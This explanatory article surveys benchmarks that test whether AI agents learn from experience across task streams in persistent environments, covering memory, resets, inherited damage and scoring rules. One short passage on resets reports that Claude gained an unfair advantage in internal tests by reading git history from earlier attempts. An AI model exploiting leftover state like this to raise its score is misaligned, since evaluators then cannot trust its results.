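# Measuring whether AI agents learn from experience across many tasks in one persistent environment

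## What carries over when an agent moves from one task to the next

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools to run searches or edit files and choosing each step based on the previous result. Since about 2024, researchers have been testing whether an agent gets better at its work as it does more of it in the same place, the way a new employee learns where a company keeps its records. Most tests of agents cannot show this because their designers wipe the agent's memory and surroundings after every task. To test for it, researchers give one agent a task stream (an ordered sequence of tasks) in a persistent environment, where files, records or other state carry over from each task to the next, and check whether the earlier work improves the later work.

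### Where an agent's memory sits

The model inside an agent normally keeps nothing from one task to the next by itself. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed while it works, and each time it runs it has only the text in its context, which other software supplies. That software, called the harness, also runs the tools and manages the model's memory. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, is one example of a harness. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. This matters when measuring learning because two harnesses around the same model can keep very different things from earlier tasks.

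A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Long tasks exceed it. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, describes an agent that reads eight reviews of ageing research at about 41,000 tokens each. The total is about 329,000 tokens, too many for a window of 200,000. Models also recall details less accurately as the window fills, even before they reach the limit.

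One remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces older conversation history with a summary. This loses information by design, and a detail that seemed unimportant when the model wrote the summary may matter three tasks later. The agent can also write notes to storage outside the window and read them back when it needs them. These notes survive the end of a session, which is why He reserves the word "memory" for them. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) uses the word more broadly, for a single evolving state that may already hold material from earlier tasks when a new one begins. In this broad sense, memory is whatever the agent keeps from earlier tasks: conversation history, notes, files, or a store that it searches.

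### What a reset does, and why designers want one

A task is a separately scored piece of work. In an ordinary benchmark, the agent starts each task with a new conversation, an empty folder and a fresh copy of the website, database or code repository. Returning the agent's memory, its environment or both to their starting state is called a reset.

Anthropic advises developers to start every attempt from a clean environment, because leftover files, cached data or exhausted computer memory can make several attempts fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent. Leftovers can also raise scores. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (a code repository's log of changes) from previous attempts.

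Independence also simplifies the arithmetic. If an agent succeeds on 60 of 100 independent tasks, its success rate is 60% with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. Suppose instead that one early mistake can spoil several later tasks, giving each pair of outcomes a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, and the standard error rises to about 16 points. With resets, a tester can average the scores, run the tasks in any order or all at once, and repeat one that crashed without affecting the others.

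Even benchmarks set in a simulated company usually start each task in a fresh environment. *TheAgentCompany* has internal websites, code repositories and simulated coworkers, and *EnterpriseOps-Gym* has databases and policies for eight areas of business. As *WorkWorlds* (2026) points out, each task in these benchmarks creates or resets its own environment, so the tasks share infrastructure but not the state of one company. An agent could complete all of them without encountering the consequences of its earlier work.

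### Three things that can persist

Suppose an agent handles ten customer requests in one day for a furniture retailer. In request 1, a customer wants a refund for a broken lamp. The agent tries the refund tool and gets an error. It searches the staff handbook, learns that refunds above $100 need a return number from the warehouse, gets one and refunds the customer. In request 4, a different customer changes their address. Request 7 is another refund above $100, and in request 9 the customer from request 4 orders a table.

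**The conversation** may carry over. If the harness keeps it going all day, the error message, the handbook page and the fix may all still be in the context window at request 7, and the agent can go straight to the warehouse. The context also contains the text of five unrelated requests, and if compaction has summarized the morning as "refunded a broken lamp", the agent no longer has the details it needs.

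**The agent's own notes and files.** Here the harness starts a new conversation for each request but keeps the agent's folder. The agent handles request 7 faster only if it wrote down the correct rule at request 1 and reads that note at request 7. A wrong note, such as "refund tool is unreliable, try twice", would do harm. The folder can also hold programs. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote a script to fetch the contacts on a simulated phone ten at a time, stopping at 130. The agent reused the saved script in later tasks, including its assumption that there would never be more than 130 contacts.

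**The state of the world.** The retailer's database now holds a refund and a new address, so the right answer to request 9 is different from what it would have been in the morning. If the agent mistyped the address at request 4, the table goes to the wrong house. This happens even if the agent remembers nothing, so a persistent world can change the score on a later task without any learning. That is a good reason to separate its effects from those of memory when interpreting results. The two can overlap, however, as when the agent leaves a comment on a customer's ticket that is both part of the company's records and a message the agent may read later.

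A tester can switch each of these on or off separately. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) cleanly isolated the effect of an agent's saved files. They left thirteen copies of an agent on a simulated island for thirty hours each, with no assigned goal. Every hour, their software cleared the conversation and reset the island but kept the agent's folder of notes and programs. On four later challenges, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time, agents with thirty hours of experience generally beat newcomers. The advantage had to come through the folder, since nothing else had carried over. The folders also preserved mistakes. One agent had recorded as fact that a certain rock could not be set down, and found out otherwise only when it tried again at a greater height.

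Froger and colleagues kept different things between tasks in two existing benchmarks. On GAIA2, where the agent is a personal assistant on a simulated smartphone, they let everything persist. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the agent fixes reported bugs in real software projects, each task starts from a specific past version of the code, so they restored the required version before each task and kept only the conversation and the agent's home folder.

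| Setting | Conversation | Notes and files | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benchmark | cleared for each task | cleared for each task | restored for each task |
| GAIA2 as a sequence (Froger and colleagues) | kept | kept | kept |
| SWE-Bench Pro as a sequence (Froger and colleagues) | kept | kept | set to each task's starting version |
| Simulated island (Cloos and colleagues) | cleared hourly | kept | restored hourly |

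### Recalling a fact and reusing experience

An agent can remember a past task without learning from it. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with an agent that has solved the equation 2x² + 3x − 1 = 0. If it is later asked for the solutions and gives them, about 0.28 and −1.78, it has recalled a fact. Those solutions don't help with a different quadratic equation, but the agent can reuse its experience by applying the formula that worked before, x = (−b ± √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a, which solves any quadratic equation.

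In practice, the distinction between recall and experience reuse depends more on how an agent uses information than on what kind of information it is. The retailer's rule about return numbers is a plain fact. An agent shows recall if it can state the rule when asked, and experience reuse if it handles request 7 more quickly or reliably because of request 1. Some tests fall in between. In an example from *DolphinBench* (2026), a simulated office user mentions in January that they like a particular coffee chain, and much later tells the assistant to order a latte without naming a shop. The assistant has to act on what it remembers, not just answer a question about it, but it has not become better at ordering coffee.

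High scores on recall tests are weak evidence of learning. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes several ways an agent can remember without learning. It may store a past event accurately but never retrieve it, or retrieve it and then ignore or misapply it. Even if the memory helps on one task, the benefit may not last through a delay, survive a change in the facts, or extend to a different task. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that score close to the maximum on LoCoMo, a widely used test of recall over long conversations, on chains of tasks in which earlier results constrain later actions. For example, an agent that bought a television in one session must choose a stand that fits it in another. The agents did poorly. Part of the drop may come from difficulty with acting rather than remembering, since a chain takes 57 steps on average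 and LoCoMo involves no tools, but the result still shows that a good recall score does not predict good use of memory.

A high score on single tasks also does not show that an agent learns from experience, because isolated tasks measure what a model learned before deployment. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Learning Bench* that a strong system can score well throughout a task stream while learning nothing from it, and a weaker one can score lower while improving. Suppose one agent scores 80% with or without its past experience, and another scores 40% without it and 60% with it. Only the second has learned from earlier tasks, yet it ranks lower by score. The quadratic equation example has the same weakness. Any current model knows the formula from training, so a correct answer to the second equation would not show whether solving the first had helped.

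### Why it matters whether agents learn on the job

People already use agents that are not reset between tasks. Froger and colleagues name the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex and the personal agents OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, all of which accumulate history, files and memory as they move from task to task. Some vendors also sell improvement as a feature. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (May 2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions for recurring mistakes and workable routines, then rewrites the agent's memory. The announcement reports that completion rates at Harvey, a legal software company, rose about sixfold in that company's own tests. It does not describe the tasks or the comparison, so a reader cannot tell how much of the rise came from experience. Buyers have little other evidence of whether an assistant will be more useful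 in its third month than in its first.

*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Epoch AI, 2026), which tests models by having them play one obscure board game repeatedly, also gives a safety reason for measuring whether agents learn from experience. Developers look for dangerous capabilities before they release a model, but a model that can pick up unfamiliar skills while it works could gain such a capability after release. A pre-release test that was accurate for the agent on its first day would then not show what the same agent could do after five hundred tasks with its notes intact.

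How much this matters depends on how much agents can learn in use. If they learn almost nothing from experience, a test that resets after every task describes the deployed agent well enough. Epoch AI saw little sign of learning in its game, and presents the benchmark partly as a way to notice if that changes. But the argument holds even if present-day agents learn poorly, because nobody can rule out learning without measuring it, and a test with resets cannot measure it.

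### From streaming questions to persistent sessions

Methods for learning from stored experience came before the tests. MemPrompt kept users' feedback to GPT-3 and retrieved it for later questions, and Reflexion had agents write down what went wrong in a failed trial. *StreamBench* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, June 2024) turned existing datasets into streams of questions and told the model after each answer only whether it was right. On medical diagnosis, the average accuracy of three models rose from about 53% to about 71% when each stored its own correct answers and looked up similar cases. These were mostly single questions rather than work in a lasting environment. *LifelongAgentBench* introduced sequences of interactive tasks in 2025, and *Evo-Memory* compared many memory designs on streams of existing tasks later that year. Research on agent memory was also growing quickly. *A Survey of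 Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that hundreds of papers appeared in 2025 and notes that most evaluations still used short, isolated tasks. More benchmarks followed in 2026. *MemoryArena* appeared in February with its chains of dependent tasks, *Continual Learning Bench* in June with six domains that experts had checked for something to learn, and Epoch AI's board game in July. *No Reset*, which appeared at the end of November, runs up to 40 ordinary benchmark tasks, unchanged, in one session.

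## Choosing the environment and deciding what persists

To test one agent on many tasks in the same environment, a tester first has to build the environment and decide what carries over from one task to the next. In most simulated companies, nothing does. Some have a long history, but other people or agents produced it. A few let the agent's own files and mistakes build up. This choice affects how much there is to learn, and whether a low score on a later task reflects poor work on that task or damage from an earlier one.

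### One company, with a fresh start for each task

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software firm with open-source programs for hosting code, sharing documents, tracking projects and chatting. Each of the 175 tasks has its own code to set up the firm before the task starts.

Each task has checkpoints worth points, and small programs award them, mostly by inspecting the state of the websites and files afterwards. The full score, S_full, is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. A second score gives partial credit:

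S_partial = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × S_full

Half the credit depends on finishing the task, so an agent that earns three of four points gets 0.375 rather than 0.75. In a later revision of the study, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% with partial credit.

*EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) is larger, with 1,150 tasks, 512 tools and 164 linked database tables covering areas such as customer service and human resources. The task writers started with a common set of data and added tables and records when a task needed them, so the company varies a little from task to task. Database queries check the final state for the intended result, broken rules and unwanted side effects. Claude Opus 4.5 did best in March 2026, completing 37.4% of the tasks. In July, Claude Fable 5 completed 51% in Artificial Analysis'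 *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026), which used a different harness. The model passed 79% of the individual checks, but a task counts as failed if any of its checks fails.

Strict checks like these work because the tester knows what the world contained at the start. In one task, the agent must create a folder for an audit and put four documents in it, and it scores zero if the folder contains a fifth file. If an earlier task had left a file in a folder of that name, an agent that did everything right could still fail.

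A tester could reset a company of this kind but keep the agent's notes. The tools and table layout would stay the same, so the agent could still learn them.

### Companies with a history

Real employees join a company that existed before their first assignment. *WorkWorlds* (September 2026) tries to reproduce this by building the company first and adding the tasks afterwards. The researchers reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from a real company's donated records, with identifying details removed. For each task, they fix a version of the company's materials, a date and an employee's job, which together determine what the agent can see and change. Two industry experts then wrote eight tasks based on real events at the company, with 72 criteria for judging the results. GPT-5.6 Sol applied most of the criteria, and human experts agreed with it on 93.8% of a sample of 240 judgments.

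The main experiment compared two versions of each task. In one, the agent could see everything the employee could, which for two of the jobs meant 775 files. In the other, it saw only the files an expert had picked for the task, typically nine. Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol made 192 attempts in total.

| | Everything the employee can see | Files picked by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed, all agents | 68.0% | 76.7% |
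| Claude Opus 5 | 79.5% | 85.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 65.3% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7% | 66.7% |
| Agent read the evidence it needed | 72.8% | 90.4% |
| Criteria passed once it had read the evidence | 84.2% | 82.7% |

The last two rows explain the difference. Agents that found the right documents did about equally well in both versions, but agents in the full company found them less often and needed about 12 tool calls to reach the evidence, compared with 8. This matters for measuring learning because one of the main things a new employee learns is where things are, and a folder of nine hand-picked files leaves almost none of that to learn. The estimate is rough because it comes from eight tasks at one company. The 95% interval for the 8.7-point difference runs from 1.0 to 15.6.

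Switching from the files one expert built to those the other built for the same task also changed the pass rate, by 6.6 points on average. The study cost about $18,000, including about $13,000 for the experts' time, and this expense helps explain why few testers build a company this way.

WorkWorlds did not test learning. Every attempt began from the same fixed state, and nothing from one task carried over to the next.

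A cheaper way to get a history is to simulate it. *OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used language models to play the staff of 23 organizations, delegating work, reviewing drafts and following up on unfinished business. One financial modelling firm started with 27 files and gained another 470 over 181 simulated days. The researchers then turned some of the assignments into 406 test tasks, each with a snapshot of what the responsible employee could see on the day of the assignment, excluding any later solution. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra met all required criteria on 74.4% of the tasks, Grok-4.7 on 58.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 on 50.7%.

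Each attempt starts in a fresh copy of its snapshot, so the agent may have to revise a flawed draft that a simulated colleague left, but never one of its own.

### Workplaces where the agent's own work builds up

*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) presents **Trainee-Bench**, a benchmark that treats the agent as an intern with several things to do at once. It has 181 task templates, such as auditing transactions or attending a meeting, which software fills with random names, files and figures. These are combined into 50 scenarios of two to six tasks each. A meeting may interrupt an audit, and an agent that misses the meeting may also miss an assignment given only there. Programs check for milestones in each task, and the score for a scenario is the average share of milestones reached.

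GLM-5 did best, completing 45% of tasks, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 35%. Gemini 3 Flash completed half the tasks in scenarios with two tasks but 36% in scenarios with six, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed about the same share in both (25% and 24%).

In a separate test of learning, the agents worked a second day on the same kinds of tasks, in the same order but with new details. Between the two days, they received feedback on the milestones they had missed and wrote down lessons. Their scores fell from 0.42 to 0.36 for GPT-4o and from 0.36 to 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. Both models got worse at easy tasks and slightly better at hard ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that a lesson about one missed milestone doesn't help, and may mislead, when the agent goes wrong at a different point the next day. That is plausible, but the new details may also have made the second day harder. Both models were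 well behind the best models of early 2026.

*CORPGEN* (Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) simulated a crowded workday by giving an agent 46 tasks at once, in a single session of up to six hours. The tasks came from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary desktop software. Software compared the finished files with reference copies, and a model helped to judge complex cases. In February 2026, one agent completed 16.7% of its tasks when it had about 12 to do and 8.7% when it had all 46. Two other agents also completed a smaller share of their tasks as the number grew.

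These percentages correspond to only 2 tasks out of 12 and 4 out of 46, and the standard error on 2 out of 12 is about 11 percentage points, more than the whole drop. The same problem affects the main result for CORPGEN, a framework that adds planning, memory and a store of past successes to an existing agent. With GPT-5.1 and the tasks grouped by application, the full framework completed 7 tasks (15.2%) and the plain agent completed 2 (4.3%). In another experiment with what appears to be the same grouping, the plain agent completed 5.

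Jaye and colleagues also saw early failures spread to later tasks that depended on them, as one would expect when nothing resets the files.

*π-Bench* (May 2026) comes closest to a long working relationship. It has five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, who each bring the agent 20 tasks in a shared workspace where files carry over. Each user's tasks include six groups of two or three in which later tasks depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent might need to reuse a file format that the user settled on several tasks ago.

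Users in the benchmark leave some of what they want out of their requests. Proactivity is the share of these unstated requirements that the agent meets or asks about before the user has to spell them out. Completeness is the share of checklist items that the agent satisfies by the end, as judged by fixed rules or by GPT-5.4. Among nine models, GPT-5.4 had the highest proactivity, at 67.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest completeness, at 67.6%. GPT-5.4 also played the users, which may have helped it, although outside checks disagreed with fewer than 4% of the judgments.

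To see whether earlier work helped, the researchers gave three models only the last task in each dependent group. Proactivity fell by 9.5 points on average, while completeness fell by only 2.5. Much of this difference arises because the simulated user eventually supplies any requirement the agent has missed, so an agent that skipped the earlier tasks can still produce good work but has to be told more. Skipping those tasks removes the agent's memory of them and any files they would have left, so the test does not show which of the two mattered.

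In only three of the seven environments does the agent's own work affect its later tasks.

| Environment | Source of the company's history | What the agent's earlier tasks leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | prepared data | nothing |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | prepared data, extended for each task | nothing |
| WorkWorlds | a real company's records | nothing |
| OfficeTown | work by simulated staff | nothing |
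| Trainee-Bench | random data for each scenario | changes within a scenario, and lessons for the second day |
| CORPGEN | files from OSWorld tasks | everything within one session |
| π-Bench | files prepared for each user | files and memory across 20 tasks |

### How an early mistake lowers a later score

Suppose the world persists across tasks. At task 3, the agent is archiving finished projects and archives an active one by mistake. At task 12, a manager asks for a list of all active projects. The agent carefully compiles the list from the company's records, but the list is wrong because it omits the project archived by mistake. The agent's score on task 12 now reflects both how well it makes such lists and inherited damage, meaning harm that its own earlier errors did to the conditions for later tasks.

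Inherited damage is a particular problem when measuring learning, because damage and learning both grow over the task stream and push the score in opposite directions. If each task an agent does has a 1% chance of ruining any given later task, the chance that task 20 is still possible is 0.99¹⁹, or about 83%. An agent whose skill stayed at 80% would score 80% on the first task and about 66% on the twentieth, so it would seem to be getting worse. If its skill had risen from 80% to 95%, it would score about 78% on the twentieth, and a tester looking only at the scores would conclude that it had learned nothing.

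An agent's work on earlier tasks can also raise its later scores without any learning. If the agent has already created a record that a later task asks for, a check on the final state may pass even if the agent does nothing during that task.

If the tester restores the world before every task, the active project is back, and the score on task 12 again depends on how the agent handles task 12. But restoration also makes the test less like deployment, where an agent has to work with the results of its earlier decisions. There, a careful agent benefits from having kept good records, and it may get a chance to notice and repair a mistake. In a restored world, careless work lowers the agent's score only on the task where it happened.

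Restoring the environment can also confuse an agent that remembers its past. In their coding tasks, Froger and colleagues tell the agent each time they switch to a new version of the code, so that it does not assume its last fix is still there. They also object to having each task build on the agent's earlier code. Outcomes would then depend on earlier patches, so a tester could not compare each task with the same task done from a fresh start.

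Restoring the world while keeping the agent's memory gives a cleaner measure of learning, but letting the world persist gives a better idea of how useful the agent would be after a month on the job.

### Keeping later tasks possible

Some tasks make others impossible even if the agent makes no mistakes. For example, an agent can do "invite Lee to Friday's meeting" and then "cancel Friday's meeting", but not in the reverse order. It can't do both "move Friday's meeting to Monday" and "cancel Friday's meeting" in either order, because whichever it does first leaves no Friday meeting for the other. A sequence of tasks is jointly feasible if an agent that does every task as intended can always do the next one.

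Froger and colleagues had to solve this problem before they could run GAIA2's phone-assistant tasks in sequence. They used a program to compare the changes each task was supposed to make and flag conflicts, then had Claude Code look for conflicts of meaning that the program had missed. They kept all 160 tasks that only involve looking things up. Of the 160 that involve taking actions, only 95 fitted into compatible sequences, so they dropped the other 65. This makes the sequences less realistic, because the dropped tasks are the ones that interfere most with the tasks around them, and such interference is common in real offices.

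Joint feasibility rules out conflicts between correct solutions, but the agent's errors can still disrupt later tasks. Froger and colleagues deliberately left these errors in place.

Snapshots keep an agent's mistakes in one task from affecting later ones. The simplest kind returns the world to its original state before each task, but then the company never changes. A tester can instead prepare a series of snapshots, each showing the world as it would be if all the earlier tasks had gone well. The company then changes over time without keeping the agent's mistakes. For this to be fair, every attempt has to start from exactly the same state. WorkWorlds checked this by rebuilding its company three times and comparing a digital fingerprint of every file.

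Designers can also keep tasks from accidentally interfering with each other. Fu and colleagues require every person and file in a scenario to have a unique name, so the agent cannot confuse two people called Sarah. This makes scoring cleaner but the office a little less realistic.

Another approach is to leave the damage in place and change the grader. *WorkBench* (2024), a benchmark with simulated email, calendar and customer databases, uses a function to determine what changes a correct completion should make. If the task is to cancel the next meeting with Carlos, that meeting should no longer be in the calendar. In a persistent world, a tester could run such a function on the calendar as it stands when the task begins. If an earlier error had deleted one of Carlos's meetings, the function would select the next remaining one. Testers also need a reliable record of changes to the world.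 WorkWorlds logs every change an agent makes to the company's record systems, then replays the log to check the final state.

### One wrong edit under three scoring rules

The furniture retailer example from the previous section shows how much the grader matters. An agent handles ten tasks in a persistent world. At task 2, a customer writes that she has moved to 18 Mill Lane, and the agent enters 81 Mill Lane. Three later tasks use her address. The agent sends her a table at task 5, books someone to assemble it at task 7, and sends a missing part at task 9. Each time it follows the correct procedure but takes the wrong address from her record. It does the other six tasks perfectly.

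In this example, each task has four checkpoints worth one point each, and in each of these four tasks, one checkpoint is the correct address. The first rule requires the agent to pass every checkpoint and uses answers fixed in advance. The second uses the same answers but gives partial credit using TheAgentCompany's formula. The third also requires the agent to pass every checkpoint, but it treats the customer's record at the start of each task as correct.

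| Scoring rule | Task 2 | Tasks 5, 7 and 9 | Other six tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, all or nothing | 0 | 0 each | 1 each | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Fixed answers, partial credit | 0.375 | 0.375 each | 1 each | 7.5 of 10 (75%) |
| Answers from the current record, all or nothing | 0 | 1 each | 1 each | 9 of 10 (90%) |

The first rule matches the customer's experience, since three things went to the wrong house, but as a measure of skill it counts one typing error four times. Partial credit reduces the penalty, but the three later tasks still lose points for an error made at task 2. The third rule counts the error once. The first rule would give the same result as the third if the tester had restored the correct record after task 2. An agent tested with and without that correction under the first rule would therefore appear to lose 30 points from working in a persistent world,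 even though it handled the later deliveries equally well.

The third rule is flawed too, because it can penalize an agent for correcting an earlier mistake. Suppose that at task 9 the agent notices the correct address in the customer's email signature, fixes the record and sends the part to 18 Mill Lane. The rule marks this wrong because the record said 81 when the task began, so the grader would have to accept the true address as well. With that change, a tester can score the same attempts under both the first and third rules and use the difference to estimate the inherited damage. For the original agent, which never noticed its mistake, the difference is three tasks out of ten.

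## Designing a task stream in which experience can help

To measure learning, a tester needs a stream of tasks in which something the agent discovers early is useful later. Suppose an agent translates a contract, then repairs a spreadsheet, then books a flight. Nothing it found out in the first two tasks makes the flight easier to book. An agent that learns well would do no better on the third task than one that cannot learn at all, so the tester could not tell them apart.

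Results from *Evo-Memory* fit this expectation. Wei and colleagues turned about ten existing datasets into streams and tested ReMem, a memory design in which the agent prunes and reorganizes its stored experience as it works. ReMem's advantage over a plain history of past tasks correlated with how similar a dataset's tasks were to each other, at 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With Claude, ReMem raised the success rate from 50% to 92% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores that follow a few patterns. On a varied set of competition mathematics problems, the rate fell from 23% to 13% (from 7 to 4 of 30 problems). With so few datasets, a correlation of 0.56 could be due to chance. The datasets with the most similar tasks also involve more interaction, which may explain part of the pattern.

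### What a stream needs

Asawa and colleagues admit a stream to Continual Learning Bench only if it meets three conditions. First, it must have headroom, meaning that agents start well below the maximum score and need to learn things specific to the environment, rather than things models already know from training, like the quadratic formula. Second, the tasks must share hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or the habits of an opponent, which the agent can discover but isn't told. Third, there must be a feedback loop, in which early tasks produce observations, such as error messages or failed tests, that help with later ones.

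The furniture retailer's rule that refunds above $100 need a return number would meet all three conditions. No model could know the rule from training, it applies to every large refund, and the refund tool returns an error when the agent breaks it. If the tool instead accepted the refund and the warehouse cancelled it a week later without notifying the agent, the agent would have no way to learn the rule.

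Two of the researchers checked each proposed stream against these conditions. Two or three experts in the field then judged whether the work was realistic, whether knowledge from early tasks would help with later ones, and whether the improvement would be large enough to show up within the stream. Each expert spent about two hours per round of review, and the researchers revised the tasks based on their comments. The experts reviewed specifications, so their approval is a prediction that a good learner would improve, and it could be wrong.

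Six streams passed, with 301 tasks in total.

| Stream | Tasks | What the agent can discover | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database Exploration | 40 | how an unfamiliar database stores its data | correct answers after few queries |
| Codebase Adaptation | 19 | the layout and conventions of two software projects | fixing a bug in few steps |
| Blind Spectrum Monitoring | 90 | which radio channels exist, including silent ones | overlap between reported and true channels |
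| Cohort Studies | 20 | what affects survival in a fictional disease | predictions that beat each study's average |
| Exploitable Poker | 120 | the fixed strategies of three types of opponent | chips won |
| Sales Prediction | 12 | growth rates and price effects across three stores | accurate forecasts |

Two of the rewards depend on how quickly the agent succeeds, so agents that already succeed at most of the tasks still have room to improve. SWE-Bench-CL, an earlier benchmark that arranged software bugs into sequences, scored only success or failure. Asawa and colleagues point out that this measure no longer leaves leading models much room to improve.

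### Forty questions about an unfamiliar database

In Database Exploration, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon products and reviews without a description of how the database is organized. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries for each question before it answers. The reward for a correct answer is

reward = 1 − (exploratory queries used / 15)

and a wrong answer earns zero.

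The underlying data are public, but Asawa and colleagues rearranged them so that the layout would be new to any model. They shortened the column names, turning "price" into "prc". They stored electronics prices in cents and the prices of office products and musical instruments in dollars. Some tables exist for only one or two of the three product groups, so a query that works for one group may fail for another. Some columns are also misleading, such as an outdated average rating that covers only 30% of office products.

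Question 8 asks for the number of verified purchases in electronics. The agent needs to know that electronics is group "g2", that the table "g2_reviews" holds its reviews, and that a 1 in the column "vrf" marks a verified purchase. An agent that remembers these facts from earlier questions needs one query and scores 0.93, while an agent starting from scratch might need three and score 0.80. The difference is small because each extra query lowers the score only slightly. Experience raises the score far more when it prevents a wrong answer, for example by reminding the agent that a price is in cents. Much of the benefit seems to have come from preventing wrong answers, since the benchmark's top-ranked agent often scored zero on these questions when it worked without its history.

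After question 20, the database changes as a company's might when its engineers move to a new system, and the agent has to notice the changes for itself. Electronics gets a new price column with updated prices, but the old column stays, so an agent that relies on its notes will get a plausible, outdated price and no error message. The review dates for musical instruments move into separate year and month columns, and 30% of the old dates disappear, so a count that uses the old column will be too low. A new column for verified purchases covers only 70% of office product reviews, so the new columns are not always better. Asawa and colleagues often saw agents hold on to incorrect early beliefs even after finding out that their answers were wrong.

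### Other ways to link tasks

LifelongAgentBench (2025) links tasks by having them share skills. The tasks involve databases, an operating system and a knowledge graph (a store of facts about how things are related). Giving agents records of earlier attempts had limited benefit, because the records contained irrelevant material and took up space in the context window. Asawa and colleagues object that the shared skills, which include standard database commands, are general abilities. A model from 2026 can already group the rows of a table, so practising this in an earlier task adds little.

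Evo-Memory runs existing tasks one after another, so any links between them are largely accidental. *AgentStream* (2026) also arranges existing agent benchmarks into streams. Reusing tasks takes little work, but the results can be hard to interpret. On Evo-Memory's question-answering and tool-use datasets, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.54 without memory and between 0.48 and 0.59 with thirteen alternative methods, most of them within 0.02 of the score without memory. The methods differed much more on the interactive datasets, where average success rose from 24% for the basic agent to 49% with a plain history and 78% with ReMem.

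In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of task stream across coding, online research and reasoning about language. They designed controlled streams so that later tasks could reuse earlier solutions, evidence or procedures, and compared these with naive streams that were not designed for reuse. The naive streams revealed little difference between memory designs, while the controlled streams showed more clearly which designs helped agents take in and use new information. A developer who tested only on naive streams might therefore conclude that a good memory design was no better than a weak one.

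A controlled stream shows what an agent can do when there is plenty to reuse, but most jobs may offer less. Shu and colleagues often saw small gains in the naive streams and on held-out test tasks, and memory sometimes made agents worse. Those results may be closer to what a buyer would experience, which is one argument for using ordinary tasks, as Froger and colleagues do.

MemoryArena makes memory necessary by having later tasks depend on earlier ones. It argues that Evo-Memory's tasks are still independent, so an agent can complete each one without having done the others. MemoryArena has 701 chains of tasks, with an average of about seven tasks each. The shopping chains mix compatible products with incompatible ones and add a further condition, such as the highest rating, so that only one choice is right. The travel chains start with one person's itinerary and add five to eight companions,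 whose requests refer to plans already made. Experts made the mathematics and physics chains by splitting the central argument of a research paper into steps, each of which relies on previous ones.

Making later tasks depend on earlier ones in this way guarantees that memory matters, but an agent that chooses the right TV stand because it remembers which TV it bought has not necessarily become better at shopping. The mathematics chains come closer to testing whether agents improve, because a method that worked for one step may work for another.

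*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) combines several kinds of link between tasks in 120 "ladders", each with five assignments for someone in a particular job. In one ladder, a team uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent lists the bugs that the design's developers have since fixed, uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old version, checks the result for security problems, and writes notices for customers who bought the chips. Later assignments may require tools, data, strategies, user preferences or professional rules from earlier ones. Files and application records carry over within a ladder, and the agent's memory carries over across all 120 ladders.

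An agent has to pass each level to reach the next, and levels it never reaches count as failures. This makes its progress look worse than it is. In the more generous of two test settings, Claude Opus 5 passed the first level of 103 ladders but all five levels of only 28. At each of the four later levels, it passed between 66% and 85% of the assignments it reached. Those rates don't show learning either, because the ladders on which the agent reaches level 5 are probably the ones it finds easiest.

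Other benchmarks also put easier tasks first. In *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), agents that act in a physical or simulated space practise on two related basic tasks before each advanced one. *ContinualSkillBench* has 100 linked tasks in each of five domains, with difficulty and opportunities for reuse increasing through the sequence. Doing the tasks in sequence generally improved performance, but the size of the improvement varied widely across models and domains. When tasks get harder, an agent's scores can fall even while it is learning, so the tester has to compare them with the same agent's scores on the same tasks without the earlier experience.

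### What the agent finds out about its results

Designers also choose the agent's feedback, which may be its true score, comments based on a rubric, another model's evaluation, or only what the environment shows.

An agent can receive an accurate score and still not know what to correct. In Sales Prediction, the agent makes 75 forecasts at a time and receives one score for all of them. Asawa and colleagues describe an agent that scored 0.945 and decided it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York. It cut the forecast to about 230 a year with almost no growth, and scored 0.936. It then decided it had underestimated the same bed frame, and predicted sales rising from 321 to 580 over five years. The agent was guessing, because the score could not show which of the 75 forecasts were wrong.

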